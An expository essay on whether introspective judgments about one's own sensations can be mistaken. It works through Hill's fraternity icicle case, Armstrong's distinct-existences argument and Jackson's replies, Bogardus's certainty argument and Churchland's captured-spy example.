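# Whether introspection of sensations is infallible: the fraternity ice-cube case and the restricted theses

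## What it would mean for introspection to be infallible

Members of a college fraternity blindfold a new recruit, or pledge, who expects a razor across his throat. They touch his throat with an icicle instead, and for a split second he believes he is in pain. Christopher Hill published this case in *Introspective Awareness of Sensations* (1988) as evidence that people can be wrong about their own sensations.

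Many philosophers have thought that a person cannot be wrong about her own sensations. Introspection is how she learns about her own mind from the inside, as when she notices that her head aches without needing a mirror or a doctor. Descartes argued in the *Meditations* that he might be dreaming the light he saw and the heat he felt, but that it could not be false that he seemed to see light and feel heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), Locke and Hume followed him, as did several twentieth-century philosophers, including A. J. Ayer and C. I. Lewis. Part of the appeal was that beliefs that cannot be false look like a good foundation for the rest of human knowledge. Philosophers and psychologists now reject the general claim almost uniformly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* reports, though narrower versions still have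 defenders.

Whether the pledge refutes any of these versions depends on their exact wording, and ordinary speech uses several of the words loosely. A *sensation* is a conscious bodily or sensory experience, such as a pain, an itch or a feeling of cold. Its *phenomenal quality* is what it is like for the person who has it. A burn and a chill, for example, differ in phenomenal quality. An *introspective judgment* is one that a person makes about her own current mental state by attending to it, and not by inference, testimony or instruments. Because such a judgment concerns the mind and not the body, she can introspect that she has a pain that feels as if it were in her toe, but not that something is pinching the toe. Sackur's *Introspection* (2026) likewise contrasts introspection with interoception and proprioception, which inform people about their bodies.

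The restriction to introspective judgments matters because people also form beliefs about themselves in other ways. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a friend who accuses you of being angry with her to hide that she is angry with you. She is usually reliable, so you wrongly believe that you are angry. This mistake doesn't count against the infallibility of introspection, because you took her word for it instead of introspecting.

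### The thesis and its converse

The *infallibility thesis* is the claim that, necessarily, if a person makes an introspective judgment that she has a sensation with a certain phenomenal quality, then she has one. The *self-intimation thesis* turns the conditional around: necessarily, if a person has a sensation with a certain phenomenal quality, then she believes that she has it. Let p stand for "Ruth is in pain" and Bp for "Ruth believes, by introspection, that she is in pain", and let the box mean "necessarily". Then the two theses about Ruth's pain are:

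- Infallibility: □(Bp → p)
- Self-intimation: □(p → Bp)

Neither infallibility nor self-intimation entails the other. Suppose Ruth has a dull ache in her shoulder all afternoon but is too busy to form any belief about it. If that can happen, self-intimation is false, but infallibility may still be true, because Ruth has made no judgment that could be mistaken. (Some people would say that an ache nobody notices is not a pain. That would defend self-intimation, but infallibility would still need its own defence.) Now suppose Ruth notices every pain she has, but once, while bracing for an injection, she mistakes the chill of the alcohol swab for a pain. Self-intimation about pain still holds, because each of her pains came with a belief, but infallibility is false, because she believed she was in pain when she wasn't.

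A single misclassification can still count against both infallibility and self-intimation, because it involves two qualities. If the pledge feels cold but judges that he is in pain, he has a false belief about pain and, for that moment, lacks the belief that he feels cold. Hill uses errors of this sort against both theses.

In *Pain and Incorrigibility*, Langland-Hassan uses the language of medical tests to distinguish two kinds of false belief about whether one is in pain. In a false positive, a person believes that she is in pain when she is not, and in a false negative, she believes that she is not in pain when she is. Ruth's unnoticed ache is not a false negative, because she doesn't believe that she is not in pain. The thesis Langland-Hassan targets rules out both kinds of error. Hill's wording of the infallibility thesis covers only beliefs that one *has* a sensation of some kind, so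 it rules out false positives but not false negatives. The pledge's error, if he makes one, is a false positive.

Langland-Hassan also distinguishes whether someone is in pain from what kind of pain she is in. A defender of infallibility could concede that people can be wrong about the kind of pain but maintain that they can't be wrong about being in pain. This position may be unstable, because if someone can mistake a throbbing pain for a burning one, she could plausibly also mistake an intense itch for a sharp pain.

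The word "necessarily" makes the thesis strong and therefore easy to attack. A critic could refute the weaker claim that people are never in fact wrong about their pains only by finding someone who was, but a merely possible case is enough to refute the claim that they *could not* be wrong. This is why philosophers can argue from a story about a fraternity. The story must still be possible as its teller describes it, and a defender of infallibility may say that "a person who believes he is in pain and is not" is a contradiction, like "a triangle with four sides". Collecting correct pain reports would not help the defender, since any number of true judgments is compatible with the possibility of a false one.

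Defenders can also add a condition to the "if" clause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection gives the example "If I judge that P as a result of normal introspective processes". Each added condition reduces the range of judgments the thesis covers, and the pledge refutes the thesis only if it still covers his judgment. But a condition can also make the thesis trivially true. Nobody would dispute that a person who judges *correctly* that she is in pain is in pain.

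### Incorrigibility, indubitability and reliability

Infallibility is one of several advantages a person might have over everyone else in knowing her own mind. Philosophers call such advantages "privileged access", and *Varieties of Privileged Access* (Alston 1971) gives the standard classification. Alston starts from the textbook analysis of knowledge as justified true belief, and most of his varieties differ in which of those three elements guarantees which others. Applied to pain, his six basic positions are as follows.

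| Position | If ... | then, as a matter of logic, ... |
|---|---|---|
| Infallibility | she believes that she is in pain | she knows that she is in pain |
| Omniscience | she is in pain | she knows that she is in pain |
| Indubitability | she believes that she is in pain | nobody can have grounds for doubting that she knows it |
| Incorrigibility | she believes that she is in pain | nobody else can show that she is mistaken |
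| Self-warrant | she believes that she is in pain | she is justified in believing it |
| Truth-sufficiency | she is in pain | she would be justified in believing it |

Omniscience is self-intimation with "knows" in place of "believes". Alston also includes knowledge in his definition of infallibility, because he thinks a belief could hardly have a better justification than the impossibility of its being false. This is questionable, since a student who correctly guesses that a theorem is true has a belief that could not have been false, as mathematical truths are necessary, but he has no justification for it. The weaker formulation, on which the belief guarantees only its own truth, is enough for the dispute about the pledge.

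People most often confuse infallibility with incorrigibility. Ayer came to hold that a person describing his present thoughts and feelings may not be infallible, "but still his word is sovereign": if others contradict him and he honestly stands his ground, nobody is entitled to say that the others are right. He could still be wrong. If no witness or brain scanner could ever establish that the pledge was mistaken, nobody could correct him, but it would not follow that he was in pain. David Armstrong, in 1963, used "incorrigible" and "indubitable" interchangeably for what Alston calls infallible, and Langland-Hassan still uses "incorrigible" in that sense, so a reader has to check each author's definition to know what that author is denying.

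"Indubitable" has at least three meanings. It may mean that doubting one's own pain makes no sense, that humans are psychologically incapable of it, or that there could be no good grounds for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on introspection defines the term by whether the person is able to doubt. Alston prefers the definition by grounds, because a mere inability to doubt is no advantage to someone who wants knowledge. He notes that small children often cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, and that religious fanatics may be unable to doubt the tenets of their sect. The pledge presumably has no doubts during his split second of fright either, but that reflects his fright rather than good grounds for his belief.

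Reliability is a much weaker property than infallibility. People are reliable about their sensations if they are rarely mistaken about them. The initiation case is almost no evidence against this, because a reliable but fallible capacity could be expected to produce one error under such odd conditions. The Stanford entry develops Crispin Wright's comparison with a person looking into a kaleidoscope. She is the person to ask which colour dominates, but she may still have misjudged it.

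Alston described several kinds of privileged access that are weaker than the logical impossibility of error but stronger than a good track record. An error might be logically possible but contrary to the laws of psychology, as water running uphill is contrary to the laws of physics. Or the privilege might hold only under normal conditions, which exclude extreme preoccupation and extreme emotional upset. Counting every combination, he arrived at 34 versions. The blindfolded pledge expects a razor and is extremely upset, so a mistake by him would not count against the versions limited to normal conditions. Nor would it count against self-warrant, the version Alston preferred, because a belief can be justified and false. He complained that critics of his day refuted one version and thought they had refuted privileged access in general.

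### Being aware of a pain and seeming to be aware of one

Some statements that look like the infallibility thesis, such as "If I am aware of a pain, I have a pain", are true merely because of what their words mean. On Hill's analysis, a person is introspectively aware of a pain when she has a pain, she believes that she has it, and the pain both causes and confirms the belief. So nobody can be aware of a pain that she doesn't have. Similarly, Alston points out that nobody can know that she feels elated unless she does, but the same is true of knowing the time of a train, so this truism gives introspection no advantage over reading a timetable.

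A substantive thesis needs a word such as "believes" or "judges", which leaves open whether the thing believed or judged is true. "Seems" also leaves this open, since a person can seem to be aware of an oasis when there is only sand. So "if I *seem* to be aware of a pain, I have one" is substantive, but it makes two claims at once, because something can seem to be so in two ways.

A *felt appearance* is an experience with a certain character, while a *believed appearance* is an inclination to believe something. Langland-Hassan calls these "sensorial" and "doxastic" appearances and credits the distinction to Eric Schwitzgebel. Langland-Hassan's illustration is the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and believes they are equal. A believed appearance can also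 occur without a matching felt one. A person who stares into an empty cookie jar may say that it appears John took the last cookie. She is reporting what she believes, and she need not have any experience of John.

If "seems" means felt appearance, the sentence about pain means that I have a pain if I have an experience that feels the way pain feels. Most people who take pain to be a sensation will accept that, but it is not a claim about judgment, so it cannot show that judgments are immune to error. If "seems" means believed appearance, the sentence means that I have a pain if I am inclined to believe that I have one. This entails infallibility about pain, since anyone who believes something is inclined to believe it. It is slightly stronger than infallibility, because it also covers people who are inclined to believe they have a pain but withhold the belief.

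One can accept the claim about felt appearance and deny the claim about belief, as Hill does when he grants that with sensations the appearance is the reality but rejects the infallibility thesis. The familiar remark that pain has no gap between appearance and reality is plausible because of felt appearance, but it implies infallibility only if one reads it as a remark about belief. Everyone can agree that the pledge has a believed appearance of pain. Whether he also has a felt appearance of pain is a separate question. If the icicle feels to him the way pain feels, then on the view just described he is in pain and his belief is true.

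### Pain as a sensation and pain as damage

"Pain" is ambiguous too. People say there is a pain in their thumb and nurse the thumb, as if the pain were a bodily condition they had perceived there. They also call pain an experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* finds both uses in common sense and argues that the second is dominant. If pain were bodily damage, a man who felt agony in an uninjured thigh would have no pain there, and a man with an injured thigh under complete anaesthesia would have one. Both results sound wrong. The definition the International Association for the Study of Pain first formulated in 1979 likewise describes pain as an "unpleasant sensory and emotional experience". Some ambiguity remains, because the note to that definition also calls pain a sensation in a part of the body. Aydede discusses how to understand that in *What Is a Pain in a Body Part?*

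Phantom limb pain shows how the two meanings differ. A man who has lost his right foot may feel severe pain that seems to be in the foot. There is no foot to be damaged, but his suffering is real. A belief that something is injuring his foot would therefore be false, while a belief that he is in pain would be true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pain gives an example from sight for comparison. Someone says she sees a dark patch on the back of her hand, then learns that she was hallucinating. She takes the statement back and says she only seemed to see one. But someone who says she feels a sharp pain in her hand, and then learns that the hand is healthy, does not take her statement back.

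Errors about damage are therefore common, but they do not count against infallibility, because the thesis is about sensations. Referred pain is another source of these errors, since the person feels the pain at some distance from the injury that causes it. The pledge may well believe for a moment that a razor is cutting his throat. That belief is false, but it is not about his mind, and he did not form it by introspection alone. The case bears on infallibility only if he also judges that he has a sensation of pain when he has none.

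## The traditional thesis and the materialist attack on it, 1962 to 1973

After his argument from dreaming, Descartes says in the Second Meditation that sensing, strictly speaking, is just seeming to see light or feel heat, and that this seeming is a kind of thinking. Because he counted feelings of warmth among his thoughts, he had little reason to ask whether he could think he felt warm without feeling warm.

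Hume wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that the actions and sensations of the mind "must necessarily appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear". This combines self-intimation (sensations appear what they are) with infallibility (they are what they appear). Goldstick (2023), in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, also names Locke and Berkeley, and thinks all four philosophers took infallibility for granted. Hume seems to offer a reason, that we know our sensations by consciousness, but Goldstick finds it hard to guess what the argument is.

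People seemed less likely to be wrong about their sensations than about their other states of mind. As Goldstick points out, people fall in and out of love without realizing it. Being in love depends partly on how someone would act and feel in situations that haven't come up yet, so they can misjudge it even after careful thought. A pain, however, seems to be fully present while someone feels it. Severe pain is the hardest case for a critic of infallibility. Eric Schwitzgebel, in a passage that Goldstick quotes, grants that people could hardly go badly wrong about really vivid pains. He is less sure about mild ones, which people confuse with itches and tingles, and he wonders whether some psychosomatic pains are sincere beliefs in pains that don't exist.

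### The argument from appearance and reality

Langland-Hassan turns the familiar remark that pain has no gap between appearance and reality into an argument:

1. Whenever someone believes that she is in pain, it appears to her that she is in pain.
2. Whenever it appears to someone that she is in pain, she is in pain.
3. Therefore, whenever someone believes that she is in pain, she is in pain.

The argument is valid, and both premises sound obvious. Premise 2 rests on the idea that a pain just is the appearance of a pain, so a pain could not appear to be present when it was absent. Phantom limbs show that the premise would be false if "pain" meant bodily damage, so a defender has to mean the sensation. But "appears" can still mean either that the pain is felt or that it is believed to be present. Langland-Hassan, following Schwitzgebel, concludes that the argument either shifts between these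 two meanings or assumes what it is meant to prove.

| "Appears" in premise 1 | "Appears" in premise 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Believed | Believed | Premise 1 is trivial, and premise 2 is the infallibility thesis itself |
| Felt | Felt | Premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 already amounts to the infallibility thesis |
| Believed | Felt | Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow |

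A critic would place the pledge in the last row, as someone who believes that he is in pain but feels only cold. Repeating that pains are what they appear to be won't settle whether the critic is right.

A parallel argument, with "not in pain" in place of "in pain", would rule out false negatives if it worked, but it fails for the same reason. The thesis could still be true, but the remark about appearance and reality gives no independent reason to believe it.

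### Baier's objection and Armstrong's answer

In the 1950s materialists began to argue that sensations are processes in the brain. Place claimed in 1954 that "consciousness is a process in the brain" faces no greater logical objections than "lightning is a motion of electric charges". J. J. C. Smart defended a similar view in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959).

As Bogardus (2011) reports in *What certainty teaches*, Baier (1962) argued in *Smart on Sensations* that if materialism is true, a person could seem to herself to be in pain and be mistaken. Many of his contemporaries could not accept this consequence. To see why it is plausible, suppose that Ruth's pain is one brain state, N2, and her belief that she is in pain is another, N1. Normally N2 causes N1. But a blow to the head or a stray electrical discharge could produce N1 alone, and then Ruth would believe that she was in pain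 when she wasn't. Anyone certain that this could never happen had a reason to reject materialism.

David Armstrong, another Australian materialist, accepted the implication and rejected infallibility instead. In his 1963 paper *Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?* he reasoned that if mental states are brain states, introspection must be "a self-scanning process in the brain", and that such a process could clearly yield wrong results. His book *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968) develops the comparison with perception (excerpted for an MIT class in Byrne and Paul 2015, *Armstrong et al. on inner sense*). Armstrong's model is the sense by which someone feels the position of her limbs. She doesn't direct an organ at them, as she directs her eyes at a tree, and she can feel only her own limbs. Armstrong held that introspection shares both features but, like perception, can be wrong.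 He added that it may still regularly give people knowledge of their minds.

Not every materialist has to accept his conclusion. Barz (2021), in *The distinct existences argument revisited*, describes an alternative that David Lewis proposed in 1972. Lewis thought that ordinary platitudes about the mind fix the meaning of words like "pain" and "belief". Suppose one of the platitudes is that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is. Then N1 may still occur without N2, but when it does, it doesn't count as a belief that one is in pain, so materialism and infallibility are compatible.

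This proposal gives an odd account of what people believe. Two pledges could both have brains in N1, flinch, and be disposed to say sincerely "That hurts!", while only one brain is also in N2. The proposal implies that the other pledge doesn't believe that he is in pain, although everything he does suggests that he believes it.

### The distinct-existences argument

Armstrong's best-known argument against infallibility doesn't depend on materialism. Barz, in *Infallibility, Acquaintance, and Phenomenal Concepts*, restates it in three steps, which for pain come to this:

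1. If two things are distinct, then it is possible for one to exist without the other.
2. Even when a person correctly judges that she is in pain, her judgment is distinct from her pain.
3. Therefore, it is possible for her to judge that she is in pain when she has no pain.

Armstrong credited the argument to Smart, who had published it in 1962. Armstrong took the principle in premise 1 from Hume, although Hume himself accepted the thesis that the argument attacks. Hume used the principle mainly to argue about causes. He thought that however regularly one event follows another, nothing in the earlier event considered by itself guarantees the later one.

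If "distinct" means only "not identical", premise 1 is false. Barz gives the example of a wooden cross. The cross is not identical to its horizontal bar, since the two differ in mass, but it could not exist without the bar. Similarly, the set {a, b, c} is not identical to a but could not exist if a didn't. "Distinct" must therefore mean not overlapping at all, with no parts, constituents or members in common.

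The principle also has to concern the things themselves and not our descriptions of them. By definition, sunburn comes from the sun, so there could be no sunburn without sunshine. But this only reflects how we use the word. The same red, sore patch of skin could have come from a lamp, and then we would have called it something else. Writing Δ for "shares no parts, constituents or members with", E for "exists" and ◇ for "it is possible that", Barz's version of the principle amounts to:

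∀x∀y (xΔy → (◇(Ex ∧ ¬Ey) ∧ ◇(Ey ∧ ¬Ex)))

The variables stand for particular things, such as this patch of skin, whatever we call them.

Premise 2 now requires that a judgment about a pain has no part in common with the pain. Barz supports this with the common view that judgments consist of concepts, much as sentences consist of words. The concept of a tree contains no bark or leaves, so presumably the concept of pain contains no pain. Since 2001, some philosophers have replied that certain judgments do contain the experiences they are about. If so, premise 2 is false for those judgments.

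Armstrong's own support for premise 2 was weaker. He argued that if being in pain logically involved apprehending the pain, any account of pain would be circular, like explaining what a cat is by saying that cats are the offspring of cats.

Langland-Hassan adds that people with schizophrenia sometimes believe that someone else's thoughts have entered their minds, or that aliens are secretly watching them. If people can hold beliefs this strange, it is hard to see why they couldn't also hold a false belief about pain.

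### Jackson's replies

Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, argued that nobody had refuted infallibility, which he called "incorrigibility". He wanted to put the burden of proof back on the thesis's critics, and did not argue that the thesis was true.

Jackson rejects Armstrong's argument about circularity because circularity is a fault in definitions. It makes "A bachelor is a man who is a bachelor" useless as a definition, but it has no bearing on whether two things are identical. He still agrees that the belief and the pain are distinct. A pain may throb and be in the hand, but it can't be correct or incorrect as a belief can, and a belief can't throb.

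What he denies is that two things must be able to exist apart. He gives two counterexamples:

- Being a husband entails having a wife, although the two spouses are different people.
- Being coloured entails being extended (taking up space), although the colour of a thing is not the same as its extension.

Armstrong might have meant only that "I am in pain" and "I believe that I am in pain" differ in meaning. Jackson answers that a difference in meaning doesn't rule out entailment. For example, "A is red" entails "A is not green", even though the two differ in meaning.

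The example of the husband doesn't refute the principle as Barz states it. The principle requires only that Prince Philip could have existed even if Queen Elizabeth had never been born, and he could have, though he would not have been her husband. Nobody could be her husband without her existing, but this is a truth about the description "her husband", like the truth about the word "sunburn".

Barz notices that this answer may also damage Armstrong's case. The principle guarantees only that the state which is in fact Ruth's belief that she is in pain could exist without the pain. That state might then no longer be a belief that she is in pain, just as Philip would no longer be a husband. Armstrong needs the further claim that the state would still be that belief, which Lewis's proposal denies. Barz thinks Armstrong's argument survives, but only if its defenders give up part of what Armstrong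 held about the meaning of psychological words.

The further claim is reasonable. A belief that it is raining is the same belief whether or not it is raining, which is how beliefs can be false. Someone who thinks beliefs about pain are different should explain why. But this defense appeals to how beliefs generally work, so the argument no longer rests on Hume's principle alone.

The example of colour and extension is harder to dismiss because "coloured", unlike "husband", doesn't describe a thing by its relation to something else. One answer is that colour and extension are not distinct in the strict sense. A surface's redness is spread over the surface, so perhaps its being extended is part of its being red. If so, the example leaves Hume's principle intact. But if colour and extension share nothing, the principle has an exception, and Armstrong can't rely on it without showing that pain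 and belief are not a second exception.

Jackson has therefore shown that Armstrong's argument is not a proof, but he has not given a reason to think that belief and pain are necessarily connected. A coloured thing must be extended because a colour needs a surface or a volume to cover. Nothing comparable explains why Ruth's judgment should require a pain, unless the judgment contains the pain or makes her state a pain.

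### Other arguments that Jackson answered

Armstrong also argued from memory. Everyone agrees that it is logically possible for a person to be wrong about whether she was in pain a few seconds ago, and the same is true of a tiny fraction of a second ago. Armstrong doubted that closing so small a gap could make the error logically impossible. Jackson replies that so small a gap can make a logical difference. It is merely incredible that a table is brown now but was not brown a millionth of a second ago, whereas it is a contradiction that a table is both brown and not brown now. The comparison leaves open whether "she believes that she is in pain now, but she isn't" is also a contradiction.

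A related argument relies on the fact that saying "I am in pain now" takes time. By the end of the sentence the speaker has to remember how she felt at the beginning, and at the beginning she can't be certain how she will feel at the end. Armstrong asked what moment "now" could refer to if the statement was to be beyond error. Jackson answers that the infallibility thesis is about what a person believes at a given time, however long she would take to say it.

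Armstrong drew a further argument from Wittgenstein, with the slogan "If you can't be wrong, you can't be right either". He argued that if a person could not be wrong about her sensations, it would make no sense to say she was right about them. Jackson's counterexample is the belief that I exist, since everyone who holds it is right even though nobody could be wrong in holding it.

Critics also appealed to brain science. Suppose neurophysiologists establish that people are in brain state B1 whenever they believe that they are in pain, and in B2 whenever they are in pain. If they then found B1 without B2, they would have strong evidence that someone believed she was in pain and strong evidence that she was not in pain. Jackson accepts this but denies that the error is therefore possible. He imagines a mathematician who has always been right about which claims are theorems. Suppose that one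 theorem entails another, and that the mathematician accepts the first but says that the second is not a theorem. We would have strong evidence for the first and against the second, although the first can't be true without the second.

This is a good reply to someone who has only a correlation between brain states and experiences. It is less effective against a materialist who thinks that the pain *is* B2 and the belief *is* B1, because for her, finding B1 without B2 would be finding a mistaken belief. The defender would then need something like Lewis's proposal.

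Finally, Jackson considers an initiation trick that Don Locke described in 1967, in which a blindfolded victim expects a red-hot poker but is touched with ice instead. Jackson allows that the victim may feel only cold. He replies that the victim believes a hot poker is touching him but need not believe that he feels painful heat.

### Certainty as an argument against materialism

Baier's link between materialism and fallible introspection can still serve as an argument against materialism. Bogardus revived it in 2011, with a more modest claim about introspection than infallibility. He thinks that people can be *certain* of some things about their experience, meaning that they are entitled to believe them whatever further evidence turns up. His example is his belief that he is not in fierce pain right now. He directs the argument at what he calls the Complex View, on which a person is a thing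 with parts, such as a body or a brain, and her mental life is, or results from, the interaction of those parts. The argument runs as follows:

1. If the Complex View is true, I can't be certain that introspection is not a series of causes and effects extended in time.
2. If introspection is such a series, I could gain good evidence that I am in fierce pain right now.
3. If I can't be certain that p is false, and p entails q, then I can't be certain that q is false.
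4. So if the Complex View is true, I can't be certain that I could not gain good evidence that I am in fierce pain right now.

Premise 2 relies on the fact that any causal process can go wrong. Bogardus illustrates it with a model in which the mind has one compartment for experiences and another for beliefs. An introspective mechanism reads what is in the experience compartment and writes a matching report in the belief compartment. A neurosurgeon could interfere so that the experience compartment registered fierce pain while the mechanism wrote "I am aware of no fierce pain". Good evidence of this tampering would give you reason to think you were in fierce pain, however comfortable you seemed to yourself.

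Bogardus finds this incredible. He is more confident that nothing could overturn his belief that he is not in fierce pain than that he has parts. He therefore rejects the Complex View and concludes that he is a simple thing, with no parts. A reader who is more confident that their mind is a brain can accept the same four steps and conclude instead that introspection never gives certainty.

One of the three objections Bogardus considers is that a simple thing might also introspect by a chain of causes, so his own view would face the same problem. He replies that someone who believes persons are simple can reason backwards from the certainty of his belief about fierce pain to the conclusion that introspection can't be a causal chain. He thinks this reasoning is harder to defend on the Complex View, because interacting parts make a causal mechanism an obvious possibility. This reply is not very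 convincing, because a soul's lack of parts doesn't rule out its learning about its pains through a chain of causes.

Another objection is that an introspective belief may partly consist of the experience it is about, which would guarantee its truth even if a causal process produced it. Bogardus chose a belief about the absence of pain to avoid this objection, since a pain that isn't there can't be part of a belief. He also argues that the guarantee is doubtful, because someone in a paint shop can look at a maroon sample and believe she is having an experience of scarlet. Even a guarantee of truth would not be enough for certainty. Suppose the number of hairs on your head is even. Then the proposition that it is even in the actual world is true in every possible circumstance, so a belief in it could not be false. But you would have no grounds for believing it unless you had counted.

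Bogardus's position is far from the traditional thesis. As the paint-shop example shows, he accepts that people make mistakes about their experiences, and his argument requires only that some introspective beliefs are certain. He could therefore agree that the pledge was wrong.

The remaining objection appeals to self-intimation, the thesis that fierce pain always includes awareness of itself. If that is true, a person who is certain that she doesn't believe she is in fierce pain can infer that she is not in fierce pain. Bogardus answers that she would first have to be certain about what she believes, and a faulty mechanism could mislead her about that too. He adds that children can be certain that they are not in fierce pain without knowing any thesis about self-intimation or being able to make the inference.

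A materialist who gives up certainty in Bogardus's sense gives up less than it may seem. The materialist must accept that evidence of a tampering neurosurgeon could give someone reason to doubt that she was free of fierce pain. But without such evidence, she has no reason to doubt it, and she may still know that she is not in pain. Armstrong similarly held that introspection can regularly yield knowledge even though it can go wrong.

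## The fraternity initiation case and Hill's argument from it, 1988

Don Locke's story about the red-hot poker was two decades old when Hill published the fraternity version, which he had heard from the American philosopher Rogers Albritton in a seminar.

In Hill's telling, the fraternity members show the pledge the razor and tell him what they will do with it before they blindfold him. He cries out when he feels the icicle, but after contemplating the sensation for a moment, he decides it is really a sensation of cold. Later, someone takes off the blindfold, and he sees the icicle touching his throat.

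Set out as an argument against the infallibility thesis, the case comes to this:

1. When the icicle touched him, the pledge believed that he was in pain.
2. That belief was about his sensation, and not about an injury to his throat.
3. He had no pain at that moment, only a sensation of cold.
4. So he had a false introspective belief about his sensation.
5. Events could happen as the story describes them.
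6. So a false belief of this kind is possible, and the infallibility thesis is false.

The cry is poor evidence for premises 1 and 2. People cry out when something startles them, and a man who thought a razor had cut him would cry out whatever he believed about his sensations. His second thoughts are better evidence, because he corrects his classification of the sensation, which he would not need to do if he had been wrong only about the razor.

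Premise 3 also depends on those second thoughts. The icicle supports them a little, since it explains why he would feel cold, but ice can also hurt. Hill is therefore using one introspective judgment to correct another. He can do this consistently because he thinks introspection is fallible but generally informative, and the pledge made the later judgment with more care. A defender of infallibility can still reply, for example, that a brief pain gave way to a feeling of cold.

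### Razors, hot irons and ice cubes

Philosophers often tell the story with an ice cube instead of the icicle, and often cite Hill's book *Sensations* (1991) instead of his article. Churchland (1999) also uses an ice cube in a similar case, in *The Epistemological Problem*, a chapter of a textbook first published in 1984. He asks you to imagine that you are a captured spy and that your interrogators repeatedly press a hot iron to your back. On the twentieth trial, they secretly use an ice cube. Churchland expects that you would react almost exactly as you did the first nineteen times, and would briefly think you were feeling pain.

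These details affect how well the argument works. An icicle is hard and may have a sharp tip, so a defender of infallibility can say that it really did hurt. A blunt ice cube makes premise 3 easier to accept if the contact is brief, since ice hurts when it stays on the skin for long. The pledge's throat is uninjured, but the spy's back already has nineteen burns, and ice pressed against burnt skin might well be painful.

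The spy has the stronger expectation because he has felt the iron nineteen times, while the pledge has only seen a razor and heard a threat. The choice of injury also matters. Churchland describes sudden extreme cold as "rather similar to pain", and this similarity helps explain the mistake. It also allows a defender of infallibility to say that the sensation was a mild pain.

Churchland considers someone who insists that the twentieth sensation was a pain because the spy took it for one. He replies by asking why the spy soon takes his judgment back if the sensation really was a pain. One possible answer is that the pain had stopped. Another is that the spy, who says that this is "not the same feeling as before", is comparing the ice with the nineteen burns. An unusual pain would also differ from those. The pledge's correction is more useful to a critic, because he decides that his sensation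 is one of cold, and not merely that it is unfamiliar.

### Errors of ignorance and errors of judgment

Hill distinguishes two kinds of error. In an *error of ignorance*, a person forms a false belief because her information is imperfect. For example, if she sees a white wall under red light, she may believe that it is pink. In an *error of judgment*, she has adequate information but doesn't take it fully into account. For example, a proofreader can miss a repeated word in plain view because she expects the sentence to be correct. Hill says that errors of judgment usually come from inattention or expectation, and that haste, preoccupation, laziness and too much information make them more likely.

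Hill thinks that people can make only errors of judgment about their sensations. Someone who looks at a wall has a visual sensation of it, and that sensation may misrepresent the wall. But she doesn't have a second sensation that might misrepresent the first, so a misleading appearance can't explain a mistaken belief about her sensation.

This claim relies on a theory of introspection that Hill defends earlier in the same article. He rejects the "Inner Eye Hypothesis", a version of which Armstrong held. According to this hypothesis, a scanning device in the mind forms representations of sensations without changing their qualities, and beliefs about sensations rest on those representations. Hill prefers the "Volume Control Hypothesis", on which attending to a sensation changes it, much as turning a knob changes the sound of a radio.

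Hill's evidence is that an itch becomes more insistent when someone attends to it, and a pain usually becomes more severe, at least for a while. If scanning didn't alter sensations, these felt changes would have to take place in the scanner. The mind would then contain two sets of felt qualities, one in the sensations and another in the representations of them. Hill objects that the second set is unnecessary, and that the pain itself gets worse, not a representation of it.

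Hill rejects infallibility for a different reason than Armstrong, who thought that an inner scanner could malfunction. Hill thinks there is no such scanner, and that mistakes arise when people classify what they feel.

Churchland is less willing to rule out errors of ignorance. He grants that people aren't aware of anything between a sensation and a judgment about it, but points out that introspection doesn't reveal most of what goes on in the mind, so an unnoticed intermediary might sometimes misrepresent the sensation. Hill's evidence from attention doesn't exclude this, because a scanner might alter the thing it scans, as a cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea. Churchland also argues that introspection would be fallible even without an intermediary, because something other than a pain could cause the judgment "I am in pain".

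### How expectation could produce the mistake

Hill suggests that anticipation can lower the threshold for applying a concept, so that a person applies it on weaker grounds than usual. He doesn't develop the suggestion, but some invented numbers illustrate how it could work. Suppose the pledge's mind scores from 0 to 100 how well his sensation fits each concept, and he applies a concept once its score reaches a threshold. The usual threshold for both "pain" and "cold" is 70, but the threat of the razor lowers the one for "pain" to 40.

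| Situation | "Pain": score / threshold | "Cold": score / threshold | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat, first instant | 45 / 70 | 60 / 70 | None yet |
| Threat, first instant | 45 / 40 | 60 / 70 | "I am in pain" |
| Threat, a moment later | 20 / 40 | 90 / 70 | "It's a feeling of cold" |

In the first instant the sensation already fits "cold" better than "pain", but only "pain" reaches its threshold. A moment later he has attended to more of what he feels, and the scores reflect the sensation more accurately. In this illustration the sensation stays the same throughout, and only his classification of it changes.

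Lowering a threshold is often sensible because it helps a person notice a threat quickly. A faint but real pain that scored 50 would be noticed with a threshold of 40 but not with one of 70. However, a lower threshold also produces more false positives. The same mechanism could produce false negatives if someone confident that an injection wouldn't hurt applied the concept of pain too reluctantly.

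The example also shows that Hill's two kinds of error are hard to keep apart. If we describe the scores in the first instant as imperfect information about the sensation, the pledge's mistake looks like an error of ignorance. Hill would presumably answer that the pledge's information is the sensation itself, and that the pledge has all of it from the start but hasn't yet used it properly. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the distinction depend on what counts as having information.

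A bigger difficulty is that expectation may produce pain as well as shift a threshold. If the threat made the icicle feel painful, the pledge's belief was true. Loonat (2009) replies to Hill along these lines in *‘Errors of Judgment’*, arguing that beliefs and expectations help to shape pains and sometimes produce them.

### An eleven-sided figure and similar tastes

Hill introduces errors of judgment with an easier example than pain. Suppose someone has a visual sensation of a figure with eleven sides. She might judge that it has twelve if she had to answer quickly, was distracted, or had been told to expect twelve. This is very plausible, since few people can tell eleven sides from twelve without counting. A defender of infallibility might reply that a sensation needn't have a definite number of sides before anyone counts them, but that is hard to believe of a large, clear figure in the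 middle of someone's view.

But the example of the eleven-sided figure concerns a complex quality, which takes some working out to recognize. A defender of infallibility could give it up for complex qualities and keep it for simple ones, such as being a pain. Hill uses the pledge case to block this reply, so his argument depends much more on that case than on the figure.

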